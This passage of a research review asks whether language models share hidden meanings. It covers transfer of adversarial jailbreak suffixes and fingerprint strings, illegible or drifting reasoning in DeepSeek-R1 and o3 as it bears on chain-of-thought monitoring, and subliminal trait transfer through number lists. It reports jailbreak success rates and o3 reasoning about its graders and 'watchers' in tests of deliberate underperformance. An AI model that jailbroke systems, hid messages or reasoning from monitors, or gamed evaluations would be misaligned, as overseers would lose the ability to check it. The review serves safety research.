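| Any of four suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The last row counts a success if at least one of the four suffixes worked, so its rate overstates how often a single suffix works. These models are obsolete, and the rates don't apply to current systems.

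The result suggested that the strings had a hidden meaning, because they looked meaningless to people yet affected models from three companies. They also worked on models that split text into different tokens, so a defect in a shared vocabulary, like the one behind glitch tokens, couldn't explain the effect. And they worked much better than asking in plain English for a reply that began by agreeing. When Zou and colleagues tried that, GPT-3.5 complied with only 5.7% of the requests and GPT-4 with 13.1%.

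They offered a more ordinary explanation for part of the pattern. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's replies, so it may have picked up some of ChatGPT's weaknesses. This could explain why the suffixes worked so much better on OpenAI's models than on Claude 2, but it doesn't explain the results on PaLM 2, which came from Google. They also found that transfer rose during the first half of a search and then began to fall, even though the suffix was still improving slightly on the source models. By then the search was probably exploiting peculiarities of those models.

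### Later tests found patchy transfer

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the search and tried the suffixes on 13 open models. They measured how much a suffix raised the share of harmful replies, using a classifier to judge the replies instead of checking for stock refusal phrases. Some suffixes transferred to MPT-7B and Guanaco-7B. On Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and one version of Starling-7B, the average increase was zero. These three models had undergone preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse replies. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

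Suffixes made on Llama-2-7B also failed on Llama-2-13B, and vice versa. If gibberish had a meaning that models share, two sizes of the same model should be among the most likely to share it. However, even suffixes made for Llama-2-13B raised its rate of harmful replies by only 4 percentage points on average. A model could also process a string the same way as the other model and still refuse because it has better safeguards. An experiment that only counts refusals can't distinguish this from a failure to understand the string.

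Testing harmless effects avoids much of this problem. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) searched for a suffix that makes a model answer in German. Akar first took the difference between a model's average internal state on German text and on English text. Adding this difference to the model's internal state while it writes pushes it towards German. Akar then looked for a suffix that would produce nearly the same internal state from the input alone. The suffix reproduced the effect almost perfectly and transferred well to other models. Developers don't train models to refuse to speak German, so safeguards didn't interfere. This suggests that some of the failures in the jailbreak experiments may have come from safeguards rather than an inability to process the string. However, a suffix that contained German words could transfer without any shared reading of gibberish.

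Suffixes can also transfer better from one model to another than in the reverse direction. *Jumping the Line* (2026) studied suffixes that make a request look as if it will need only a short answer, which can affect software that schedules requests by expected length. In its tests, suffixes made on Llama-3-8B cut the predicted length by 58.8% on Mistral-7B, while suffixes made on Mistral-7B cut it by 25.2% on Llama-3-8B. Both models' actual answers also became shorter, though by less than the predicted lengths did.

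### Models with similar internal states

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tried to predict which models would be vulnerable to the same attacks. They compared 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. Using each model as the source and every other model as the target gives 380 pairs.

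To measure similarity, they gave every model the same 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they recorded the model's internal state at the last token, about four fifths of the way through its layers. These states are lists of numbers whose length differs between models, so they can't be compared directly. Angell and colleagues therefore found, within each model, the 100 other prompts with the closest internal states to each prompt. The similarity of two models is

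(neighbour links found in both models) / (neighbour links found in either model)

If two models' lists share 50 of their 100 neighbours for every prompt, each pair of lists contains 150 different neighbours in total, so the models' similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. Two random lists would share only about one neighbour.

To measure transfer, the researchers applied 33 jailbreak methods (ways of getting around a model's safeguards) to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts. They collected ten replies to each prompt from each model, and another model scored every reply from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave. A prompt's strength on the source model was the average score of its replies. A prompt succeeded on the target model if at least one reply scored 0.5 or more. The transfer score is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the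 source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed. A transfer score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect prediction.

No pair of highly similar models had weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer, so high similarity seems to be enough for transfer but not necessary. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Angell and colleagues averaged the transfer scores for the two directions, so the 380 ordered pairs provide only 190 separate results. They also chose to compare the layer that best predicted transfer, which probably makes the relationship look somewhat stronger than it is.

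The transfer score measures how well strength on one model predicts success on another, so it can be high even if few prompts succeed. The study is also only partly about gibberish, since just two of the methods it lists use suffixes from a search program. Most of the others use readable tricks such as role-play, or simple encodings.

A second experiment tested whether making models more similar increases transfer. Angell and colleagues trained three student models on teacher models' replies to 52,000 harmless instructions. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, meaning the models went from agreeing on about 44 of every 100 neighbours to about 59. Attacks that worked on the student, including new gibberish suffixes made for it, then worked better on the teacher. The students and teachers came from different developers, so the effect didn't require models that began training from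 the same random weights.

This is better evidence than the comparison of existing models, because the researchers changed the similarity themselves. But learning from a teacher's replies changes a student in many ways, and the gains in transfer didn't closely follow the gains in similarity. The experiment also makes Zou and colleagues' explanation for Vicuna more plausible, because a model became a better stand-in for another just by imitating its harmless replies.

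### The internal direction tied to refusal

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) examines which features of a suffix make it transfer from one model to another. It builds on an earlier discovery about the "refusal direction", which is a model's average internal state on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones. Adding this direction to the model's internal state makes it refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse harmful ones less often.

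A suffix can move the model's internal state along this direction. If *a* is the state after the request alone and *a*′ is the state after the request with the suffix, the suffix's push is

*a* · *v* − *a*′ · *v*

A positive push means the suffix moved the model away from refusing. Ball and colleagues also measured how far the suffix moved the state in all other directions, how close the original request was to the refusal direction, and how similar different requests were in meaning.

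The revised version of the study made 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four open models, then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, for 990,000 combinations per model. An increase of one standard deviation in the push multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 in Llama 3.2, 13 in Qwen 2.5, 18 in Vicuna and 35 in Llama 2. The same increase in similarity between two requests' meanings at most doubled the odds that a suffix made for one would work on the other. Movement in other directions mattered less than the push. When the analysis included all the features of the suffix and request together, this movement raised the odds of success in two models and lowered them in the other two.

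The refusal direction is the part of a model's internal state that controls refusal, so a suffix that reduces it should lead to fewer refusals. It isn't surprising, then, that this reduction predicts whether a suffix works. It remains unexplained why a particular string of gibberish causes the reduction, and why it sometimes does so in two different models.

Most of the data also concern transfer between requests within one model. For transfer between models, Ball and colleagues analysed only Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, with 9,900 combinations in each direction. Suffixes from Llama worked on Qwen more often than the reverse, and those with a larger push were again more likely to succeed. Suffixes from Qwen worked on Llama too rarely to show any pattern.

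They also ran two interventions. First, they reworded the requests and found that versions closer to the refusal direction were harder to attack, but the correlations were only −0.08 in Qwen and −0.18 in Llama 3.2. Second, they changed the search to favour a larger push. In Llama 3.2, this raised the success rate from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting, but the two strongest settings lowered it to about 1%. The push therefore seems to have some causal effect, but increasing it gives only a modest improvement.

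### Strings that work on only one model

Other researchers have searched for strings that *don't* transfer. *TRAP* (Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way for a developer to check whether someone else's chatbot is secretly running the developer's model. The developer asks the chatbot for a random number and adds a suffix that makes the developer's own model give a number chosen in advance. Other models should give some other number, so getting the chosen number suggests that the chatbot is running the developer's model.

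When the chosen answer was a four-digit number, suffixes made for each model produced it 95.2% of the time on Llama-2-7B, 97.0% on Vicuna-7B and 100% on Guanaco-7B. Gubri and colleagues tried the suffixes on nine other models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, and none gave the chosen number more than about 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter versions of the three target models never gave it.

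The suffixes were this specific only because Gubri and colleagues had removed clues to the answer. At first, the search put the answer into the suffix as digits, number words or Roman numerals, or in French, so they barred 432 tokens connected with numbers. For suffixes made on Llama-2-7B, other models gave the chosen number 3.82% of the time with no tokens barred, 1.35% with only digits barred, and 0.13% with the full list barred. One suffix made with only digits barred contained "forty", "seven" and "XIII", and Guanaco-13B, which was not used in the search, consistently answered it with 4713.

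This is some of the best evidence about what transfers. A person could also find the clues that helped Guanaco-13B. Once the researchers removed such clues, the remaining gibberish still controlled the target model but had almost no effect on the others. The words that survive in Duan and colleagues' searched strings suggest the same thing, since the strings also worked on several models and people could recognize much of their content.

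The search favoured model-specific strings, though, because it ran for three times as many steps as Zou and colleagues' search and usually used just one model. Gubri and colleagues also searched on Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B together. The suffixes produced the chosen number 84.8% of the time on Vicuna and 81.8% on Guanaco, but never on the other eight models. A search can therefore find gibberish that has the same effect on two chosen models but not on others.

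Some changes to a chatbot's standing instructions made these fingerprint suffixes less reliable. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) describes later versions that are less affected by such changes and by further training, but also shows that a perplexity filter can block the strings with little harm to ordinary use. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) classifies TRAP as active fingerprinting, meaning that the auditor has to query the model and read its reply.

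A model can be identified without gibberish. *Forty Questions* (2026) identifies a model from its one-word answers to simple requests such as "Name a color". Forty answers were enough to pick the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of cases. Models differ consistently even when they answer plain questions, so a peculiar response to gibberish doesn't imply a private language.

### What a shared reaction can carry

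If a string affects two models in the same way, the models must have something in common. They may have been trained on similar text, one may have been trained on the other's replies, or both may have a refusal direction that the same string can affect. As with shared glitch tokens, this doesn't mean that either model has received a message.

If a sender can choose among *n* suffixes, each with a distinguishable effect on the receiver, each choice conveys at most log₂ *n* bits. For example, a sender whose suffixes could make the receiver answer in any of eight languages could convey up to three bits per suffix, but only if the choice of language depended on information the sender had.

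In the jailbreak experiments, every suffix was meant to make the model comply, so there was no varying message to recover. The number did vary in the fingerprint experiments, and a choice among 10,000 four-digit numbers can carry up to about 13.3 bits. However, only the models used in the search could reliably recover the number once the visible clues were gone. The search also needed access to the receiver's weights and used 20 tokens of gibberish to convey what a sender could write openly in four digits. Gubri and colleagues suggest hidden messages as a possible use, but note that the strings might first have to look more natural.

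A fairer test of whether models share a hidden reading would vary the message and test new models. Researchers could use several models to search for suffixes that each produce an answer in one of ten languages, barring any words that hint at the language. They could then try the suffixes on models from other developers. Guessing would match the intended language 10% of the time. A much higher score would show that models can recover the intended language from gibberish that people can't read. As with the other strings found by search, it still wouldn't show that a model would write such suffixes by itself.

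## Collapsed and unreadable reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3

Reasoning models sometimes write strange text in the middle of ordinary work. Unlike searched strings and suffixes, this text meets the emission condition, because nobody supplies it or searches for it. It could also easily depend on what the model knows, since the model writes it while working on a problem. The two best-known examples come from DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3. Much of R1's nonsense probably came from a faulty server, whereas o3 picked up its odd vocabulary in training.

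### Jose's measurements

Jose's 2025 study covered 14 reasoning models. To test R1, Jose took 100 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, removed the answer options to make them harder, and had R1 answer each question three times. GPT-4o then scored every chain of thought for illegibility. Text that scored 5 was moderately legible, with some clumsy sentences or confusing notation, and much of the text that scored 7 or more was gibberish. R1 averaged 4.3. In its chain of thought for one chemistry question, R1 wrote "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one" shortly before the answer.

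Jose also found that accuracy fell by 53% when a model had to answer from only the legible parts of its reasoning. This suggests that the illegible parts weren't pure noise, but removing them also left gaps that models don't normally encounter in text they continue, which could itself lower accuracy. The illegible parts may also have contained a few ordinary words and numbers that mattered, as the seastar string did. Removing the same amount of legible text and comparing the two drops in accuracy would help to separate these explanations.

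Another of Jose's experiments gives less support to the idea that illegible reasoning is useful. Jose collected 100 attempts at each of 100 questions and compared the legible ones with the illegible ones. Accuracy rose with legibility on some questions and fell on others, with very little overall correlation. If gibberish were a better way to reason, the less legible attempts should have been right more often.

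### R1 on another server

Jose had used R1 through a hosting company called Targon. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist ran the same code with a different company, Novita, and got much more readable text:

| | Targon (Jose's run) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Scores of 3 or more | 79.3% | 33% |
| Scores of 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Scores of 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
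| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

(Jose's paper gives 29.4% for scores of 7 or more, but nostalgebraist couldn't reproduce that figure from the published data.)

The accuracy figures bear on an earlier objection from Jose, who recalled that the hosts with readable output were the ones that advertised a compressed version of R1, with its weights rounded to save memory. If so, the gibberish might have been R1's true behaviour, and the readable text a side effect of compression. But as far as nostalgebraist could tell, both companies used the same rounding, and a copy degraded by compression shouldn't give better answers than the original. With about 300 answers from each server, the small rise in correct answers could be due to chance, but the fall in incorrect ones is probably too large to explain that way.

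The difference was bigger on the questions where Targon's output was least legible, with an average score of 7 or more. Targon answered 78% of these incorrectly and Novita 48%. We should expect part of this gap anyway, because choosing questions on which Targon's output was poor favours Novita. DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own service, so nobody can compare either company's version with an official one.

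Jose found the rerun convincing and conceded that the evidence didn't support some of the paper's claims. Jose also regretted relying on the hosts' labels instead of testing which hosts ran the model properly, and added that GPT-4o had given poor scores to some reasoning that was legible but hard to follow.

Jose still defends the evidence that models get some use out of illegible reasoning, and thinks, without much confidence, that the results for Qwen's models depend less on the host. Illegible reasoning could also help a model, but less than legible reasoning would have. nostalgebraist accepts this, and claims only that R1 did worse with the gibberish than it would have with readable text. nostalgebraist suspects that the gibberish didn't help at all, but hasn't tested this. One test would be to stop R1 where the gibberish starts and make it answer immediately.

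### Other measurements of legibility

In a separate study, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro score chains of thought from 0 for gibberish to 4 for text that is easy to follow. R1 got 99.2% of the available marks on a mixture of hard science, mathematics and puzzle questions. The grader could recognise gibberish, since scores fell to between 0% and 50% when the researchers encoded good chains of thought, filled them with nonsense words or rewrote them in o3's style.

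Emmons and colleagues scored only correct answers, which makes the models' reasoning look more legible than it is, because illegible reasoning often leads to a wrong answer. In Jose's R1 data, about 70% of the chains of thought with illegibility scores of 7 or more ended in wrong answers. But the other 30% made up roughly a tenth of all the correct and partly correct answers, so if R1 normally wrote like this, Emmons and colleagues should have found quite a few of them. They found no chains of thought with a legibility score below 2, from R1 or any of the four other models they tested.

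The post *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) also reports that illegible reasoning was hard to reproduce with open models, and warns that model graders can rate the same text differently and that some may mark it down for Chinese words that make sense in context. In a related test, a researcher gave QwQ, one of Qwen's reasoning models, complete chains of thought and had it answer from them. QwQ did better with the less legible ones, but the difference disappeared after the researcher controlled for length.

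Outside hosting doesn't explain every case. DeepSeek's developers ran R1-Zero, a predecessor of R1, themselves and still reported poor readability and mixed languages. They had trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. They then trained R1 on readable examples, partly to fix the problem.

Later DeepSeek models also write a kind of shorthand, and 1a3orn has looked at whether it is the beginning of a private language. On logic puzzles about animals, DeepSeek V3.2 drops verbs and spaces as its reasoning gets longer, and shortens "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs". These abbreviations don't necessarily save tokens, even though DeepSeek penalised long chains of thought in training. "Dog" is one token while "Dg" is two, and one passage took 92 tokens in shorthand but 89 when 1a3orn wrote the words out in full.

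Occasional Chinese phrases in the reasoning also suggest that the shorthand comes from human notes. One contained the wrong character for a syllable pronounced *dào*, an easy mistake for someone who types Chinese by sound. The model doesn't type, so it presumably learned the mistake from people's hurried notes. If the shorthand does come from human notes, other models can probably read it, but so can a person who knows English and Chinese.

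An auditor needs to treat these cases differently. DeepSeek's shorthand may well describe the puzzle the model is working on. But if a faulty server scatters near-random tokens through R1's reasoning, those tokens carry no message from R1, and a second model that finds a message in them is confabulating.

### Where o3's vocabulary came from

OpenAI normally shows users only a summary of o3's chain of thought, so the evidence comes mainly from transcripts that OpenAI and outside testers have published. In one, while working on a chemistry question, o3 writes "But vantage illusions parted", then "Ok overshadow", then "Let's compute". "Marinade" and "disclaim" also recur. According to nostalgebraist, R1's gibberish looks like tokens picked at random from the whole vocabulary, whereas o3 keeps returning to the same few dozen English words.

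Researchers from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research found that "overshadow" appears up to 60,000 times as often in o3's reasoning as in general web text. Such strange words were more frequent on GPQA's science questions than in tests for deceptive behaviour, so they aren't just a reaction to being tested for misconduct. 1a3orn had suspected that the published examples were heavily cherry-picked, but accepted from these figures that the words are very common.

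OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) traces some of the vocabulary through o3's training. During reinforcement learning on hard problems, which came before safety training, o3 reasoned more and more about how someone might be grading or monitoring it. It also used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often, and their meanings shifted as o3 increasingly used them for whoever or whatever was checking its work from outside the task.

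The meaning of "Redwood" has drifted even further. Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, but o3 uses "Redwood" for almost anything connected with safety or evaluation. In the five tests that OpenAI studied most closely, o3 wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI".

The repetitive strings seem to have come mostly from safety training. Bronson Schoen, a coauthor of the metagaming study, reports that strings such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" were far rarer before it. This surprised Schoen, who had gathered from OpenAI's papers and statements that safety training didn't much affect how readable the reasoning was. OpenAI has released only a few transcripts from before safety training, so outsiders can't check how large the difference is.

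Later OpenAI models show no steady trend in their use of non-standard language. Outside testers saw "marinade", "illusions" and "overshadow" in GPT-5's reasoning too. In November 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found limited evidence that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max used less of this language than GPT-5. But Apollo Research found that 0.55% of the reasoning tokens in GPT-5.3-Codex were in non-Latin scripts, about 34 times the share for GPT-5. The non-Latin words often made sense in context, and were more frequent when the reasoning had fallen into loops.

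### Drifting meanings or useless residue

Schoen and nostalgebraist both think that o3's long repetitions probably do nothing, but they disagree about what the rest of its vocabulary shows. Schoen claims that many other uses have a meaning, often close to but not the same as the normal English one. For example, o3 often writes "disclaim illusions of" something in places where a reader can roughly follow it. Schoen compares reasoning from before safety training to private notes on a phone, which are useful to the person who wrote them and nearly unreadable to anyone else. Schoen thinks that reinforcement learning makes meanings drift by default, and that models that write clear English probably do so because their developers put pressure on the chain of thought.

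nostalgebraist thinks the vocabulary is more likely an accident of how OpenAI trained its models. Models from other developers write much clearer reasoning, and some of them are more capable than o3, so strong reasoning evidently doesn't require such language. o3 also switches frequently between uses that might mean something and plain loops, which makes the meaningful uses look less like a working code.

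If o3 sometimes fell into repetition on a hard problem and still found the answer, the useless words could survive training, as 1a3orn's comparison with lucky socks suggests. Meta's researchers reported something similar with CWM, a model for writing code. Gibberish usually became rarer early in reinforcement learning, but it could increase later, when training reinforced successful attempts that happened to contain it.

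Both views partly fit how o3 uses these words. In "They may test overshadow", "overshadow" takes the place of a noun, as if it stood for something. In "we can elegantly pick overshadow to appear not incompetent", it seems to add nothing, and the phrase reads better without it. "Marinade" appears 114 times in one set of transcripts from a test for deliberate underperformance, 100 of them in the phrase "they parted disclaim marinade". The whole phrase could have a meaning, as an idiom does, but "marinade" by itself can't be adding much if it nearly always appears in the same phrase.

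The comparison with other developers is also hard to interpret. If every developer except OpenAI trains its models to reason in clear English, those models' clear reasoning doesn't show what happens without such training. But as nostalgebraist points out, one could dismiss any readable model this way, because outsiders rarely know how a developer trained it. OpenAI's safety training also apparently made o3's reasoning more repetitive, which counts against the argument.

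The evidence that meanings drift is strongest for words like "watchers", because OpenAI could follow their use from one stage of training to the next. An auditor is also least likely to notice these words. A simple comparison of word frequencies picks out "disclaim" and "overshadow" immediately, but OpenAI's researchers needed extensive manual review to find "watchers" and "aggregator". An auditor who looks only for gibberish may therefore find only words that mean little.

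Even with the full transcripts, OpenAI couldn't always tell why o3 had misbehaved. It used a second model to flag reasoning about grading and oversight, so a model can evidently identify the topic of such text. But the researchers had no independent record of what o3's reasoning meant, so they couldn't score a more detailed interpretation.

### Asking the models about the words

If the words had a stable meaning, we might expect the models that use them to read them well. A few people have informally tested whether they do.

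One user asked o3 to design a Sudoku puzzle and scattered "disclaim", "marinade", "illusions" and similar words through the request. o3 designed the puzzle without mentioning them. When the user replaced them with words such as "glitch", "quantum" and "buffer", o3 remarked on the odd phrase and the new words influenced its answer. Another user saw the same thing with GPT-5, but hadn't tested it rigorously.

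Another user then reran the second prompt, and this time o3 mentioned only that it was aiming for "a more glitchy feel". Unlike "disclaim", "glitch" makes sense as a theme for a puzzle, which may be why o3 used it and passed over "disclaim". When the same user tried near-synonyms of the original words, such as "renounce" and "sauce", o3 interpreted them as a request to leave out references, though the prompt had never mentioned references. The users could see only summaries of o3's reasoning, so o3 may have commented on the words in parts they couldn't see. Even if o3 does reliably ignore its own odd words, that is little evidence that it can read them, because it gets no information from a word it ignores.

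Asking for definitions has worked no better. While writing a program, GPT-5 noted in one transcript that it had to "ensure marinade", followed by an instruction to use an older OpenAI model. METR's evaluators couldn't establish what the word meant. When a user showed GPT-5 the passage and told it that this was its own reasoning, it replied that "marinade" was its shorthand for a hard requirement that must be "baked into" the solution. The definition fits the passage well, but anyone could have guessed it from "ensure" and a loose cooking metaphor. When another user asked several times, the answers included "must keep", "let this soak in" and unrelated suggestions.

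nostalgebraist gave o3 eight of the words in a row and told it to think about them until it had worked them out. o3 counted the letters in each word, looked for anagrams, tried synonyms and shifted the initials along the alphabet. Partway through, it fell into a loop of the very same words, repeated one phrase 14 times and added "(lol)". It never remarked that it had just produced the kind of text it was trying to interpret.

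If a private code exists, o3 should know it better than other models do, so this failure is evidence against one, but only weak evidence. Schoen objects that a model may handle a word differently when reading a user's message than when writing its own reasoning. Similarly, people can often use a word correctly without being able to define it. All of these tests also involved a handful of prompts and no known correct answer, and "marinade" might mean several things or nothing. The tests are good evidence that models confabulate definitions for o3's words, but very weak evidence about whether the words affect o3's own reasoning.

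OpenAI could test that directly by deleting the odd words from saved chains of thought, or swapping them for random ones, and seeing how often o3's answer changes when it continues from the edited text. To test whether another model can read the words, OpenAI could have outside models guess o3's final answer from the original and edited versions, without seeing the question. Outsiders can't easily run either test because they lack o3's weights and most of its transcripts. gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's larger open-weight model, would have been a convenient substitute, but researchers who looked for the odd words there didn't find them.

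### What weaker models get from a partial chain of thought

Researchers have run controlled tests of whether one model can use another's ordinary reasoning. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) proposed a measure called transfer utility. They collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open reasoning models, which each answered 7,033 questions in mathematics, science and legal logic. They kept only the questions that all 12 models had answered correctly, and cut each chain of thought at many points. They then gave the question and the opening part of the reasoning to two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, which continued from there to an answer.

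The main score is the small models' average accuracy across all the cut-off points:

(accuracy with the first 2% + accuracy with the first 4% + … + accuracy with 100%) / 50

For example, if a small model fails until it has seen 60% of a chain of thought and succeeds from there on, it answers correctly at 21 of the 50 points and the score is 0.42. The score is high if the reasoning becomes useful early.

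A second score measures whether the useful steps are spread evenly. If *h*(*x*) is the share of chains of thought for which a small model first succeeds at point *x*, this score is

−Σ *h*(*x*) log *h*(*x*) / log 50

It is 1 if first successes are equally common at every point and 0 if they all happen at the same point, for example if every chain of thought gave the answer in its first line.

The table shows each model's accuracy, its rank by chain-of-thought length (1 is the shortest), and its rank on the main transfer score.

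| Model | Accuracy | Brevity rank | Transfer rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 5 | 9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 11 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 7 | 6 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 2 | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 7 | 5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 2 | 8 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 9 | 4 |
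| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 1 | 7 |

GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model but the second least helpful to the small models, ahead of only Magistral-Small. This is probably because it writes concisely and leaves out steps that only a weaker model needs. Its chains of thought were the least repetitive and among the shortest. Emmons and colleagues gave the model 99.7% for legibility and a slightly lower 96.7% for whether its reasoning contains every necessary step. The grader noted some final solutions that the reasoning never mentioned or supported.

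Longer chains of thought generally helped the small models more, with a correlation of 0.68 between length and transfer. Length doesn't fully explain the ranking, which stayed fairly similar after Roytburg and colleagues controlled for it. The ranking also stayed similar when they cut off each chain of thought just before the correct answer first appeared, so the small models weren't simply copying the answer. Stronger readers produced much the same ranking.

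Roytburg and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between accuracy and transfer, with a correlation of −0.39. This overstates the trade-off across models. The correlation between the overall ranks in the table is only about −0.17, and two of the four most accurate models, Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, ranked first and third for transfer. R1's high transfer rank is further evidence that its reasoning is usually readable, at least when it gets the answer right.

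Missing steps can also make errors harder to catch. Roytburg and colleagues had Phi-3-Mini judge whether chains of thought on mathematics problems were correct, and scored it from 0 to 1 on how many errors it caught and how rarely it raised false alarms. Phi-3-Mini scored 0.83 on GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning when another model had inserted an error. On problems that most of the models got wrong by themselves, it scored 0.47 on GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, 0.63 on the smaller GPT-OSS's, and 0.85 on R1's. On science questions, transfer didn't predict how well Phi-3-Mini spotted errors once the researchers controlled for length, probably because it didn't know enough science.

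This experiment has a known right answer and several good checks, but it doesn't test degenerate text. The small models saw the original question, so they could partly solve it themselves, whereas Sullivan and Koller withheld the question from their outside readers. Roytburg and colleagues also left out OpenAI's closed models, which provide only summaries of their reasoning. The method could be adapted to o3's vocabulary by checking whether removing the odd words makes weaker models do worse.

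### Loops and collapsed conversations

Researchers don't seem to have published any experiment in which a second model reads a repetition loop and its interpretation is scored against a known answer. The same is true of collapsed conversations, in which two models talk to each other until their messages turn repetitive or nearly empty. For example, Anthropic reported in 2025 that two copies of Claude Opus 4 talking freely often drifted into gratitude and spiritual themes, and sometimes ended with emoji or blank messages. Researchers have studied how often loops and collapses occur and what causes them, but those studies don't show whether another model can learn anything from the text.

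A loop can carry little information. When o3 repeats a phrase 14 times, the first copy may reveal what it was working on, but the other 13 are almost completely predictable. The number of copies could convey up to four more bits if the model could deliberately stop after anywhere from 1 to 16 copies. However, Pipis and colleagues' explanation of loops suggests that the model is stuck, and random sampling is a more likely reason for it to leave the loop than a deliberate choice.

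To test this, researchers could give a model one of ten problems, wait until it falls into a loop, then show a second model only the loop and the ten problems and ask which problem the first model was given. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time, and the second model would probably do much better because loops often repeat words from the problem. The important control would be to show it a single copy of the repeated phrase. If it did as well with one copy as with 14, the repetition would not have helped it identify the problem.

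A test of collapsed conversations would need a fact that only one of the two models knows. The researchers could give one model the fact, let the two talk until the conversation collapses, and have a third model choose the fact from a list using only the last few messages. They should repeat the test with conversations in which neither model knew the fact, to see which answers the third model tends to choose anyway. They should also check whether either model mentioned the fact openly before the collapse, since the last messages might then only repeat what an auditor could already have read.

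## Number sequences that pass a trait through training

In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a teacher model's trait by training on the teacher's outputs, which never mention the trait. These outputs are usually lists of numbers. To a person, they look as meaningless as a loop does, but they aren't degenerate in the same way, because the teacher produces them at the researchers' request.

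### Teaching a model to love owls

Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), since published in *Nature*. Their main teacher was an ordinary chat model with a standing instruction that began "You love owls". They gave it a few numbers and asked it to continue the list. They discarded replies that contained anything but numbers, then trained a student on the rest. The student started from the same base model as the teacher but never saw the instruction. After training, it named owls as its favourite animal more often, although they had not asked the teacher to hide anything in the numbers.

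Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) found in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* that the original code also works on open models. Each teacher wrote 30,000 replies, and they kept 10,000 after filtering. Training on any numbers might change which animals a model names, so they trained control students in the same way on numbers from a model without the instruction.

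The effect varied by trait and model. Among Qwen2.5-7B students, the control named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of replies, while the student of a Trump-loving teacher named him in about 78%. But students whose teachers loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Ministral 8B hardly changed for any trait.

### Whether the effect is an artefact of LoRA

Most of these experiments train the student with LoRA, a low-cost method that freezes the model's weights and learns a small correction to them. A table of weights *W* becomes

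*W* + (α/*r*)*BA*

where *B* and *A* are two much thinner tables, α sets the size of the correction, and *r*, the rank, limits how many independent directions it can have.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer of the trait was weak at low LoRA ranks, strongest at middle ranks and weak again at high ranks. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. They concluded that the effect was an artefact of LoRA.

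However, they used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for every rank. When Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) tuned it separately for each rank in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, the lowest ranks transferred best. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained and about 1% for the untrained model. Full training also transferred the preference strongly with 500,000 lists, but repeating 10,000 lists forty times did not make up for the missing data.

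LoRA therefore does not cause the effect, but it makes transfer much easier when data are limited. Feng and colleagues suggest that this is because making a model love cats takes only a simple change. A student whose weights can change more freely can memorise individual lists instead, which becomes harder as the number of different lists grows. In line with this, a penalty on large weights raised a rank-128 student's rate of naming cats from 0% to about 80%.

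Nief and colleagues' other main finding, that the preference can depend on the instruction used in training, still stands. They trained a Qwen student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, under a standing instruction that identified the student as ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of replies under the same instruction, but in only 0.9% when the instruction identified it as Qwen. Feng and colleagues tested their students under the instruction used in training, so their results don't show whether the preference would persist under a different one.

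### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, training a student on a teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher if both started from the same weights. To illustrate the argument, suppose a model has just two weights, *a* and *b*, and its preference for cats is *a* + 2*b*.

1. A developer trains the teacher to like cats. Training changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the result, so *a* rises by 0.1 and *b* by 0.2.
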